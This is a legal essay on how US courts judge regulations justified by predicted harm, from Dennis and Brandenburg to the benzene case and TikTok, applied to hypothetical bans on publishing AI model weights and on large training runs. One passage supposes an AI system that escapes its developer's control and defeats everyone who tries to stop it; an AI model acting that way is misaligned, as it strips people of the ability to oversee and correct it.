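Even if a legislature has authorised a control on AI, a developer can argue that it restricts speech and that the danger is speculative. The Supreme Court has not settled on one standard of proof for speech restrictions justified by predicted harm. In 1951 it upheld prison sentences for conspiring to advocate a revolution, although nobody had attempted one. In 2011 it struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children because the state could not prove that the games harmed them.

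### Gravity discounted by improbability

In July 1948 a federal grand jury indicted leaders of the American Communist Party under the Smith Act, which made it a crime to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. The grand jury charged them with conspiring to organise a party that would teach and advocate revolution, but did not allege any violence, or a date for it. The trial judge told the jurors to convict only if the defendants intended to overthrow the government "as speedily as circumstances would permit". After a nine-month trial, the jury convicted all eleven defendants.

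The defendants relied on Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's test from *Schenck v. United States* (1919), which allowed the government to punish speech only if it created a "clear and present danger" of a harm the government had a right to prevent. No uprising was present in 1948. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Dennis v. United States*, the appeals judge Learned Hand asked how long a government must wait to act after discovering such a conspiracy. Under his formula, courts should ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justifies the restriction needed to avoid the danger.

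The Supreme Court upheld the convictions by six votes to two in *Dennis v. United States* (1951). Chief Justice Fred Vinson adopted Hand's formula and wrote that the government need not wait until "the putsch is about to be executed". He considered it irrelevant that the party had attempted nothing between 1945 and 1948, because a disciplined group stood ready to act when its leaders thought the time was right. He also cited international tensions and uprisings in other countries.

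Hand's formula applies the expected-loss calculation to speech, but Vinson never estimated how improbable the harm was. He refused to treat the chance of success as the criterion, since even a doomed revolt would do damage. He also described protection from armed revolt as the value on which every other value depends. With the harm rated that high and its probability left unmeasured, it is hard to see what evidence could have helped the defendants. They could not put the question of danger to the jury either, because the trial judge had decided it as a matter of law, and Vinson agreed that this was a judge's job.

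The formula has less authority than the result, because Vinson wrote for only four of the eight justices who took part. Justice Jackson voted to uphold the convictions because he thought the government could punish the conspiracy itself. He would not have applied the clear-and-present-danger test, because it would have required judges to predict the course of world politics, which he thought courts were unfit to do. A judge estimating the chance that an AI system will escape human control would face a similar difficulty.

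### Why imminence blocks an argument from size

Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, invited a Cincinnati television reporter to a rally on an Ohio farm. The reporter's film showed 12 hooded figures, some armed, around a burning cross. Brandenburg said at the rally that if the president, Congress and the Supreme Court kept suppressing white people, there might have to be some "revengeance". He also announced a march on Congress by 400,000 people. An Ohio court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison under a 1919 law against advocating violence as a means of political reform.

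The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), holding that a state may not forbid advocacy of lawbreaking unless it is directed to "inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to bring that action about.

Hand's formula allows a larger harm to make up for a smaller probability, but *Brandenburg* does not. The government must show intent, likelihood and imminence separately, and none of them depends on how many people might die. A call for violence in ten years' time is therefore protected whether it is for a brawl or a revolution.

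The usual reason for requiring imminence comes from Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1927 that if there is time to answer bad speech with discussion, the remedy is more speech rather than enforced silence. The Court applied the rule strictly in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973). A protester had shouted that the crowd would take the street "later", and the justices overturned his conviction partly because he named no specific time.

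The Court did not overrule *Dennis*. A footnote in *Brandenburg* said that *Dennis* had upheld the Smith Act on the theory that the Act already embodied the new principle. That account is generous, because Vinson's opinion in *Dennis* said the government need not wait. Justice William Douglas wrote in a concurrence that *Dennis* had distorted the older test "beyond recognition", and that the threats in such cases were "often loud but always puny". A government lawyer may still cite Hand's formula, but it would no longer support a conviction for advocacy alone.

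*Brandenburg*, however, is a rule about persuasion, and instructions for making a weapon don't work by persuading anyone. Brandeis's reason for waiting, that more speech can answer dangerous speech, is weak here because counterarguments don't make the instructions less effective. The law review article *Is It Better to Be Safe than Sorry* includes bomb-making instructions among the disputes in which causation is central, so a court has to ask whether publication raises the chance of an attack.

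A federal appeals court took a similar view in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers. A man had followed the manual when he murdered three people. The court let the victims' families sue and held that *Brandenburg* did not protect the manual's detailed instructions. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the motion, that it intended criminals to use the book. A developer that publishes a model for researchers would not concede that it intended criminals to use the model.

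### Stopping publication in advance

In June 1971 *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* began publishing material from a classified history of American decisions in Vietnam, known as the Pentagon Papers. The government asked the courts to stop them, and in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971) the Supreme Court refused. In a brief unsigned opinion, the Court said that any prior restraint bears "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity" and that the government had not met its burden.

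The Court did not say what would meet that burden, so later courts have looked to the justices' separate opinions. Justice William Brennan's test, as summarised in Sacramento State's *New York Times v. US*, was whether publication would inevitably, directly and immediately cause an event comparable to endangering a troopship at sea. Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice Byron White, asked whether disclosure would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country or its people.

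Both tests require near certainty, however large the harm. Brennan allowed that modern weapons might justify suppressing, even in peacetime, information that would set off a nuclear holocaust, but the government had not claimed that the Pentagon Papers would do anything like that. Justice Thurgood Marshall relied instead on the fact that Congress had considered giving the executive power to stop such publications and had declined. His reasoning supports the procedural view.

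Eight years later, a judge heard a case close to Brennan's exception. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, had commissioned the freelance writer Howard Morland to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. Its managing editor sent the draft to the Department of Energy in February 1979 and asked it to check the technical details. The department replied that much of the draft was secret under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

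In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction against publishing an article on hydrogen bomb design. He had read sworn statements from scientists on both sides, including the physicist Hans Bethe, who said the design described in the draft did not appear in the public literature. Warren accepted that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", since it requires a large industry and many skilled people. But only five countries had the weapon, and he thought the article could help a medium-sized nation avoid dead ends and build one sooner.

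He reasoned that if he wrongly ruled against the magazine, he would seriously infringe its rights, but a later court could correct the error. Wrongly ruling against the government could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He relied on this "disparity of risk" and on a statute Congress had passed against disclosing such data. The government had no such statute to rely on in 1971. He added that the likely harm would have justified an injunction even without the statute.

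Warren's comparison was unfair because he weighed the usual result of wrongly blocking the article against the worst imaginable result of wrongly allowing it. On his own findings, the likely harm from wrongly allowing it was that another country might get a bomb some years early, which is serious but far less so than annihilation.

Warren's wording also became firmer where the law required it. He wrote in his discussion that the article "could possibly" help a nation move faster, but he formally found that publication "will result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage", which is nearly Stewart's test word for word. Warren could call the damage immediate only by counting the faster spread of knowledge as the damage, because any bomb would come years later. The argument that model weights cannot be recalled once published has the same weakness, since it counts the release itself as the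 damage when any catastrophe might come much later.

*The Progressive* remained under court order for six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. In September a small newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed a letter about the bomb. The government gave up its case a day later, Babcock and O'Toole (1979) reported in *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* in *The Washington Post*. The magazine ran the article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*.

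*Progressive* is weak precedent because Warren was a trial judge and the appeals court never decided whether he was right. A government lawyer can cite it as an example of a judge stopping a publication because of the risk of mass death. A developer can answer that the order failed because other people worked out the secret and printed it. That answer is less convincing for model weights, because an amateur cannot reconstruct a particular file of weights from public sources the way one can reconstruct an idea, although a rival company may train a similar model.

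### When courts accept a forecast

The Court has been more willing to accept predictions when a law does not single out speech by its content. In 1992, Congress required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations because it expected that the companies would otherwise drop many stations, which would then decline. When cable companies challenged the law in *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994), the Court applied intermediate scrutiny because the rule did not depend on what a station broadcast.

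Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that legislators often must make predictions from incomplete evidence and that courts should respect those predictions. But he also required the government to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that the law would relieve them in a "direct and material way". The government had not yet shown that enough stations were in trouble, so the Court sent the case back. After another 18 months of evidence-gathering, the government won 5–4 in 1997.

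*Turner* helps a legislature that has gathered evidence. The government did not have to wait for local broadcasting to collapse, but it did have to show that cable companies were dropping stations and that the dropped stations were harmed. The "concern" that California's legislature recorded in SB 53 would not by itself be enough to justify a ban.

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court accepted a forecast of danger on less evidence, although the law restricted speech by its content. An American human rights group wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, or PKK, how to settle disputes peacefully and petition the United Nations. The State Department had listed the PKK as a terrorist organisation, and federal law made it a crime to give such a group training or expert advice. The group argued that advice on peaceful methods could hardly cause violence.

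Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, accepted the judgment of Congress and the State Department that even peaceful help could free a group's resources for attacks and make the group look legitimate. He wrote that the government did not have to "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle" when trying to prevent harm in matters of national security and foreign affairs. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, objecting that nobody had shown how teaching people to petition the United Nations would help them kill anyone. Roberts limited the ruling, noting that the law left people free to speak in support of the PKK on their own and that the Court was not suggesting Congress could apply the same ban to help for domestic groups.

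California lost a year later in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Its law banned the sale or rental of certain violent video games to minors, with a fine of up to $1,000. Six medical and psychological associations had declared in 2000 that more than 1,000 studies pointed to a causal link between violent entertainment and aggression in some children. Justice Antonin Scalia, applying strict scrutiny, found that the studies did not prove that games made minors aggressive. He also found that any effects were small and no different from those of other media that California did not restrict, such as Saturday morning cartoons.

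In *Brown*, California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link, but argued that a legislature may make a predictive judgment. The Court rejected that argument and held that "ambiguous proof" was not enough, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2011) reported. *Turner* did not help the state, because the cable rule in that case had faced only intermediate scrutiny. For AI, *Brown* suggests that a statement signed by hundreds of experts will not satisfy strict scrutiny if the studies behind it are inconclusive.

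Scalia also rejected a way of avoiding the test, relying on *United States v. Stevens* (2010), in which the Court refused to let the government remove protection from a new category of speech by weighing its value against its social costs. That balancing closely resembles Hand's formula. A legislature that wants to treat weapon recipes as unprotected speech would instead need to show a long tradition of restricting them. It could cite the Atomic Energy Act, whose secrecy rules date from 1946, but those rules cover only nuclear weapons.

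The most recent major case about a forecast of harm is *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). Congress had passed a law effectively banning the video app TikTok, which had more than 170 million American users, unless it was free of Chinese control by January 19, 2025. Chinese law required TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, to assist state intelligence work. Congress feared that China would use the app's data to track federal workers or blackmail people.

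TikTok did not seriously dispute how much data it collected, but argued that China was unlikely to demand it. The Court upheld the law without a dissent. It assumed that the First Amendment applied and used intermediate scrutiny, because the concern about data was unrelated to the content of the videos. It gave the government's informed judgment "substantial respect" and called the forecast that China might demand the data "at least a reasonable inference based on substantial evidence". The government did not have to prove that China had already done so.

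Congress also feared that China would secretly alter what Americans saw on the app. The D.C. Circuit (2024) had accepted both concerns and found that the law satisfied even strict scrutiny. The Supreme Court did not rule on the manipulation concern, because it found that Congress would have passed the law over the data concern alone. The Carolina Journal's *Supreme Court upholds federal TikTok ban taking effect Sunday* reports that Justice Gorsuch approved of that restraint, because what some people call covert manipulation others call "editorial discretion". The justices warned that they had decided the case quickly and meant their reasoning to be narrow.

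The level of scrutiny explains only part of the difference between these cases, since the review in *Holder* was demanding too. The subject also matters, because judges have long deferred to Congress and the president on foreign threats, and California, as a state, could not claim that deference. Even on foreign threats, the president needs legal authority to act. In 2020 President Trump tried to ban dealings with TikTok under the 1977 emergency powers law, and federal courts blocked him because the law did not give him that power, as the Court recounted in *TikTok*.

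The cases also differed in the kind of evidence that was missing. Psychologists had spent decades testing whether violent media make children aggressive, and California was asking the Court to overlook weak results. Nobody can run an experiment on what the Chinese government or the PKK will choose to do, so if the Court had insisted on proof, the government would have had to wait for the harm to happen.

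Researchers can test whether an AI model helps people make a weapon, but they cannot test whether a terrorist will use it to do so. A court could sensibly require solid evidence, as in *Brown*, that the model helps, and accept a reasonable inference, as in *TikTok*, that a terrorist would use it.

### A ban on publishing model weights

Suppose a law forbids developers from publishing the weights of any model that may help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. The legislature has test results in which such models gave good answers about growing viruses, but no attack has occurred. Whether a court upholds the law depends heavily on which legal standard it applies.

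| Test | Likely result for the ban | View the result favours |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity discounted by improbability, from *Dennis* | Valid | Deference |
| Intended, likely and imminent lawbreaking, from *Brandenburg* | Void, if the test applies | Speech-protection |
| Sure, direct, immediate and irreparable damage, from Stewart's opinion in the Pentagon Papers case | Void | Speech-protection |
| Comparison of the two mistakes, from *Progressive* | Valid | Deference |
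| Strict scrutiny, as in *Brown* | Probably void | Speech-protection |
| Intermediate scrutiny, as in *Turner* and *TikTok* | Probably valid with good test results | Ordinary-regulation |
| Deference on national security, as in *Holder* | Probably valid for Congress, doubtful for a state | Procedural, and partly deference |

Under Hand's formula, a court would easily uphold the ban, because a pandemic that killed millions would be grave enough to justify it even if the chance of one were slight. The ban would clearly fail under *Brandenburg*, since the developer doesn't intend an attack and nobody can say when one might come. But a court would probably not apply *Brandenburg*, because releasing model weights doesn't urge anyone to do anything.

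Stewart's test is harder for the state to meet, because showing that a model "may" help does not show that it will "surely" cause damage. The test applies to prior restraints, so a legislature might try to avoid it by punishing developers only after they publish. That would defeat the purpose of the ban, since a fine cannot undo the release of the weights. Publication is dangerous because it is irreversible, which is also why the state needs to act beforehand, when the law must meet the strictest test.

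Warren's reasoning would support the ban, perhaps more strongly than it supported his own order, because a reader of Morland's article needed a national industry to build the bomb, whereas making a pathogen might need only a small laboratory. But Warren reviewed one article and identified particular concepts in it that he could not find in public sources. A ban on every model that may help someone make a pathogen is not based on such a finding.

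Under strict scrutiny, the state would need to show that the model itself causes the danger. A model's good answers to written questions would probably not be enough, because a reader might still fail in the laboratory or could find the same answers in a textbook. A controlled trial would be much better evidence if it showed that novices with the model did far better at laboratory work than novices with only the internet. The state would also have to explain why it did not restrict other sources of the same help.

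If a court treated the ban as regulating what a model can do rather than what it says, intermediate scrutiny would apply, and the existing test results might be enough proof of danger. Under *Turner*, the state would still have to show that the ban would directly and materially reduce that danger, which would be hard if equally capable weights were already available from abroad.

Congress would be in a better position than a state to defend such a law, particularly if intelligence agencies had evidence that foreign groups were seeking such models. But it could not rely entirely on *Holder*, because the law in that case stopped Americans from working with listed foreign groups, while this one would stop an American company from publishing to everyone.

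The ban could have a better chance in court if it applied only after a model had substantially helped novices in a laboratory trial. The government would still have to infer that somebody would use the model to kill, but the Court accepted that kind of inference in *TikTok*.

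## What courts have required of health and safety regulators

If a judge decides that a rule on AI models regulates a product and not speech, the free speech tests do not apply. The government's lawyers can then rely on more than a century of cases in which officials acted against smallpox, asbestos, lead and benzene without knowing how many people would fall ill. Judges in those cases seldom required proof that the harm would occur. They looked more closely at whether officials had studied the evidence, explained their conclusions and stayed within the powers a legislature had given them.

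### From smallpox to Covid

In February 1902 smallpox was spreading in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the city's board of health ordered every resident without a recent successful vaccination to get vaccinated. A state law authorised the order and set a fine of $5 for adults who refused. Henning Jacobson refused, saying an earlier vaccination had made him seriously ill. He offered to prove that vaccines were dangerous, but the trial judge excluded all his evidence.

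In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a fine for refusing smallpox vaccination. Justice John Marshall Harlan accepted that some doctors saw little or no value in vaccination, but wrote that the legislature, not a judge or jury, should choose between the two medical theories. A court could strike down a health law only if it had "no real or substantial relation" to public health or plainly violated the Constitution.

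AI researchers disagree too, so that passage helps a state defending an AI rule. But Harlan relied on the facts that smallpox was already present and increasing in Cambridge and that doctors had used the vaccine for about a century. A state that fears harm from a future AI system cannot show that the harm is already occurring, and it has no remedy with a long record. Harlan also said that courts could step in if officials used the power arbitrarily or went far beyond what safety required.

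In May 2020 the Court refused, by five votes to four, to block California's limits on church attendance during the Covid pandemic. Chief Justice Roberts cited *Jacobson* and said that judges should not second-guess officials acting amid uncertainty. But in November, in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn, New York v. Andrew M. Cuomo* (2020), the Court voted five to four to block an order by New York's governor. The order limited religious services to 10 people in "red" zones and 25 in "orange" ones, while many shops in the red zones had no limit.

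Justice Gorsuch, in his concurrence in the New York case, gave three reasons why *Jacobson* did not help the governor. First, the Court in 1905 had asked only whether the law was reasonable, but it now applies strict scrutiny when officials treat worship worse than comparable secular activity. Second, Jacobson himself had claimed an implied right to bodily integrity, while the First Amendment expressly protects religion. Third, Jacobson could avoid the vaccine by paying $5, worth about $140 in 2020, but worshippers in a red zone had no similar way to avoid the restrictions. Gorsuch added that any reason to defer to officials because the disease was new had "expired" as the pandemic approached its second year.

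The dissenters did not think the governor had discriminated. Howe (2020) reports in *Justices lift New York's COVID-related attendance limits on worship services* that Justice Sotomayor thought his order treated worship better than comparable secular gatherings. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* notes that the majority included the newly appointed Justice Barrett. She had replaced Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had voted to leave California's limits in place.

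Covid was killing more Americans each day in late November than in late May, so the danger had not shrunk. A government that restricts AI during an emergency should therefore expect judges to ask for better reasons after a year, even if the threat has grown.

### Acting before anyone has proved harm

From 1955 the Reserve Mining Company processed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and it eventually discharged about 67,000 tons of waste a day into Lake Superior. The federal government and three states sued, and from 1973 they argued that the waste contained fibres like asbestos. Studies had found many extra cancer deaths among workers who inhaled asbestos, but nobody knew whether it was harmful to swallow the fibres, as people in Duluth were doing with their drinking water. After hearing more than 100 witnesses over 139 days, the trial judge ordered the company to stop its discharges at once,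 which meant closing the plant.

In *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), Judge Bright wrote for a federal appeals court that nobody had shown any harm to public health and that the danger was not imminent. The court still required the company to end the pollution, but gave it a reasonable time to move the waste onto land and clean up its air emissions. Dr Arnold Brown, an expert appointed by the trial court, had testified that he could not predict any cancer in Silver Bay, but that as a physician he could not consider "with equanimity" the exposure of people there to a known human carcinogen.

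The trial court had also commissioned a study of tissue from dead Duluth residents who had drunk the water for at least 15 years. The plaintiffs' main medical witness said in advance that if the study found no appreciable quantity of fibres, he would risk a professional opinion that the water had so far been safe. The study found almost none, and the plaintiffs then argued that the samples were too small for the result to count. Bright held that the result did not clear the company but weighed heavily against immediate closure. A judge could likewise treat an AI model's good test results as a reason for a milder order, but not for ending the case.

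The court had reason to be patient. The plant produced 12% of the nation's iron ore, according to Resources for the Future's *Compromise on Taconite*, and a few more years of dumping would add gradually to a risk that had built up since 1955. The company's deadline to stop dumping in the lake was eventually set for April 15, 1980, according to *Environmental Justice*, a timeline of the dispute. A deadline five years away would not stop a developer who is about to publish a dangerous model's weights.

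A year later the D.C. Circuit, in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), applied similar reasoning to leaded gasoline. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) control a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger" public health. Manufacturers argued that the agency had to prove actual harm from gasoline alone. Such proof would have been nearly impossible, because people also absorb lead from food and old paint, and lead in the blood is the same whatever its source.

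By five votes to four, the court upheld a rule that cut lead in gasoline over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon. Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that a hurricane can endanger a town even if it misses. He wrote that danger combines probability and severity, so the agency could act on "a lesser risk of a greater harm" as well as on a greater risk of a lesser one. This reasoning resembles Learned Hand's formula from *Dennis*, though the lead rule did not restrict speech. The agency had to give adequate reasons for its predictions, but it did not have to prove them as facts.

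The Environmental Law Reporter (2011) observed that Wright fitted the lead decision into normal judicial review only by going to great lengths to minimise how unusual such predictions were. Both cases differ from AI because they involved a known poison. Nobody disputed that lead is toxic in high concentrations or that asbestos had caused cancer in workers, and the scientists disagreed about smaller exposures. With AI, experts disagree about whether any danger of extinction exists at all. Wright also gave great deference to the agency's reading of "endanger", which a court would not do after *Loper Bright*.

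### The significant risk that OSHA never found

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, but there was little evidence that it did so at 10 parts. In one study, Dow Chemical had found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers where it expected 0.2, but its researchers thought other chemicals might be to blame. OSHA relied instead on a general policy of presuming that no amount of a carcinogen was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and then setting the lowest limit that industry could meet. OSHA estimated that the new limit would require $266 million of investment and benefit about 35,000 workers.

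In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), five justices voted against OSHA's new limit on benzene. At oral argument, according to *Safety Law—Occupational Safety and Health—The Benzene Case*, Justice John Paul Stevens said, "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result." Stevens wrote for four of the five that "safe" does not mean free of all risk, and that the statute required OSHA to find a significant risk before it acted. Justice William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote because he thought Congress had unconstitutionally left the basic choice to the agency. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that workers would now bear the burden of medical uncertainty.

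In a passage that only two other justices joined, Stevens said that OSHA had to show it was more likely than not that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million of benzene posed a significant risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant if regularly inhaling gasoline vapour had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal. He added that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket", and that OSHA could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

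The examples offer limited guidance because one concerns a single drink and the other a long exposure. If all 227 million Americans in 1980 had drunk five glasses of water a day, a one-in-a-billion risk of death per glass would have meant about 400 deaths a year. A regulator could reasonably consider those deaths worth preventing. Any threshold for AI would also need to specify a unit, such as the risk per model released or per year.

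OSHA might have won if it had used its opponents' figures. An industry witness calculated that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of death for each worker, half the risk that Stevens thought a reasonable person might call significant. But OSHA rejected the estimate and never said whether two deaths were enough to be significant. In 1987 it adopted the stricter limit again, this time with its own estimate of the deaths it would prevent.

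The test can also lead an agency to leave an industry alone. In 1985 the Labor Secretary found too little evidence of a significant risk from dust in cottonseed mills, according to a brief by the U.S. Department of Justice. Medical experts unanimously recommended health checks for the workers, partly to collect evidence for a better estimate of the risk. Stevens had said that OSHA could require monitoring at exposures below its limit and lower the limit later if the results justified it. The reports that SB 53 requires from AI developers could similarly provide evidence before a legislature considers a ban.

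### Predictions at the frontier of science

The Court was much more lenient in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told licensing boards considering new power plants to assume that buried nuclear waste would have no significant effect on the environment. Nobody had yet built a permanent burial site, so the commission was predicting how one would perform over thousands of years. The Court unanimously upheld the assumption. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science.

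The agency in this case had predicted safety, which supporters of AI regulation sometimes forget, so a future AI agency that approved a risky model could claim the same deference as one that blocked it. O'Connor had good reasons to trust the commission on this point. It had discussed the uncertainty openly, used the assumption for a limited purpose and deliberately overestimated other releases of radioactivity. OSHA, by contrast, had asked the Court to accept a presumption about all carcinogens in place of a judgment about benzene.

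An AI agency with a clear statute would have a good chance in court if it did four things that these judges looked for.

| What the agency needs | An example from the cases | A version for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| A record | The EPA published three studies of lead and health, and twice invited comments | Publish the tests that models passed as well as those they failed |
| Reasons | The nuclear commission explained why doubts about buried waste should not affect each licence | Explain why it believed one group of experts over another |
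| A stated threshold | OSHA lost because it never found that the risk at 10 parts was significant | Specify the harm, its probability and the period |
| Review | An appeals court replaced Reserve's immediate closure with time to convert | Let the developer ask a court for a milder order |

### When a citizen sues over the same fear

In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that was almost ready to start. They feared its collisions might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed *Sancho v. Department of Energy* that September without ruling on the physics. The United States had paid less than a tenth of the cost and did not control the machine, so the environmental law the two men relied on did not apply.

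An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010 for another reason, holding that a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury that entitles a person to sue. It added that the American government's failure to write an environmental report would not cause the Earth's destruction. A similar complaint failed in Germany.

The Supreme Court was equally strict in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they expected the government to intercept their conversations with people abroad. The Court held, by five votes to four, that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The plaintiffs' fear depended on guesses that officials would target their contacts, use this law to do it, get a special court's approval, succeed in intercepting the conversations, and pick up the plaintiffs' own calls. Justice Breyer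 replied in dissent that the future is never certain and that courts had often accepted a reasonable probability of harm. The majority acknowledged in a footnote that a "substantial risk" had sometimes been enough.

A citizen who sued an AI company over the risk of extinction would have to rely on an even longer chain of events. The company would have to build a far more capable system and lose control of it, and the system would then have to defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

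A court could dismiss a citizen's suit over runaway AI and still uphold a statute meant to prevent it. The Constitution lets federal courts decide only actual disputes, so a plaintiff must show that they have suffered, or are about to suffer, a particular injury. Legislatures can act on a danger that everyone shares and that may never materialise, and an ordinary safety law needs only a plausible reason.

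The rule makes it easier to sue a regulator for being too strict than for being too lax. A developer facing a fine or a ban has a definite injury, but someone who thinks the regulator too lax usually cannot show one. Congress could not fully correct this by letting anyone sue, because the Court held in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) that people who have suffered no concrete harm cannot sue in federal court, even if a statute authorizes it. States may find it easier to sue. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) the Court let a state sue over climate change and described the risk of catastrophe as remote but real, though rising seas had already begun to cover the state's coastal land.

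The judges in the collider case dismissed it for lack of standing, so they did not have to assess the physics. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson considered what a judge should do if she could not dismiss such a case on that ground. She would be unable to check the calculations herself, and many of the physicists able to explain them would have a professional interest in seeing the collider run. Johnson proposed that she examine questions a court is competent to judge: how settled the underlying theory was, whether the calculations might contain mistakes, whether the organisation running the collider had been careless about risk, and who stood to gain from the answer.

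Johnson found it telling that the case for safety had changed. Physicists first said that colliders lacked the energy to make black holes. When new theories suggested that the Geneva collider might make some, they said that the holes would evaporate, and when other theorists questioned that, they turned to evidence from dense stars. A judge should be careful about drawing conclusions from this history, because scientists are supposed to replace weak arguments with stronger ones. But Johnson's questions suit AI well, since companies assess the safety of models they want to sell. A judge should also ask the same questions of researchers whose funding depends on concern about catastrophe.

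### A finding of extinction risk under the benzene test

Suppose Congress creates an AI safety agency under a statute worded like OSHA's. The agency finds that very large training runs pose a significant risk of human extinction and limits their size. Half the experts it consulted put the chance of extinction this century at 1 in 10, and the other half put it at 1 in 100,000.

The size of the risk would not be the main obstacle. Extinction would kill everyone, so the chance of the event is also each person's chance of dying in it. The higher estimate is a hundred times Stevens's example of one in a thousand. The lower one falls between his two examples, where he gave no guidance. But even the lower estimate implies an expected 80,000 deaths in a population of 8 billion, far more than anyone predicted from benzene. On Wright's reasoning in *Ethyl*, a harm this severe would justify action even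 at a low probability.

Disagreement among the experts would not defeat the agency's case either, since Stevens allowed an agency to err on the side of caution. But the agency could not simply average the estimates. The average is about 1 in 20, and nearly all of it comes from the pessimists' estimates, so the agency would be adopting their view without saying why. Under Stevens's test, it would have to show that the risk was, more likely than not, significant.

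The evidence behind the estimates is a harder problem. Scientists disagreed about how to extrapolate from deaths at high benzene exposures to deaths at low ones, but each side could show a court its data and method. No one has a measured death rate from which to extrapolate to human extinction. Stevens allowed cautious assumptions "in interpreting the data", but an agency regulating AI would have little besides assumptions. Justice Lewis Powell, who joined most of Stevens's opinion, also wrote that OSHA had to find that a lower limit would significantly reduce the hazard. The AI agency would likewise need evidence that its cap on training makes extinction less likely.

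A court would therefore probably reject the finding if it rested on expert forecasts alone. The agency would do better with a narrower claim that a laboratory trial can test, such as how much a model helps novices make a pathogen. It could then estimate how many people might try, and publish the range of deaths its assumptions imply. A judge could check each step, even if the final number remained very uncertain.

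Congress could also change the test, because the benzene case interpreted one statute, not the Constitution. Stevens noted that Congress had sometimes made the party opposing a rule prove that a substance was safe. An AI statute could do the same, or it could let the agency act when a model "may endanger" many lives. But Stevens also warned that letting an agency regulate without finding any significant risk might give it too much legislative power. Congress could address that concern by setting the threshold itself, for instance a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a model would help cause more than 50 deaths, and by specifying what kinds of evidence could show that a model meets it.

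## How earlier technologies were regulated on predictions of disaster

Opponents of AI rules compare AI to the printing press and the camera, while supporters compare it to aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants. Today's warnings will probably look foolish in fifty years if AI is like the camera, but regulators should act before the first accident if it is like a reactor. Both sides can find support in the history of six earlier technologies, which courts treated very differently.

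### Boilers and reactors

Steam boilers are a poor precedent for acting on a prediction, because they had been killing people for decades before Congress regulated them. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi 1994) cites an estimate that steamboat explosions killed about 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848. After an explosion near Memphis killed about 60 people in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute to investigate. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that water inside a boiler broke down into explosive hydrogen. Congress did not pass a safety law until 1838, after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people.

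In that first law, the U.S. Congress barred anyone with a financial interest in making engines or boilers from serving as an inspector. But the law did not specify what inspectors should check, and their income came from the $5 that the boat's owner paid for each inspection. Many inspections were perfunctory, and Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect on explosions. Illinois's audit rule for AI developers contains a similar ban on financial interests, and the developer pays the auditor, so the rule's value will depend on how thorough it requires audits to be.

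The 1852 law was much stricter. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure, and engineers and pilots needed licences. The U.S. Congress also told officials to refuse papers to any passenger steamboat that did not comply. Explosions per million person-miles fell from 0.0079 in 1852 to 0.0022 in 1853.

Steamboats had been getting safer since the 1820s, so the law was not the only cause of the improvement. Langlois and colleagues estimated that without it the explosion rate would have been more than four times as high in 1853, but less than twice as high by 1860. They suggest that federal research may have saved more lives than the rules did, which is plausible, but they did not measure the effect of the research.

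The owners of the steamer *Daniel Ball* challenged a penalty for running without a licence. They argued that Congress could not regulate a boat that never left Michigan, but did not deny that boilers were dangerous. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1871 because the boat carried goods bound for other states.

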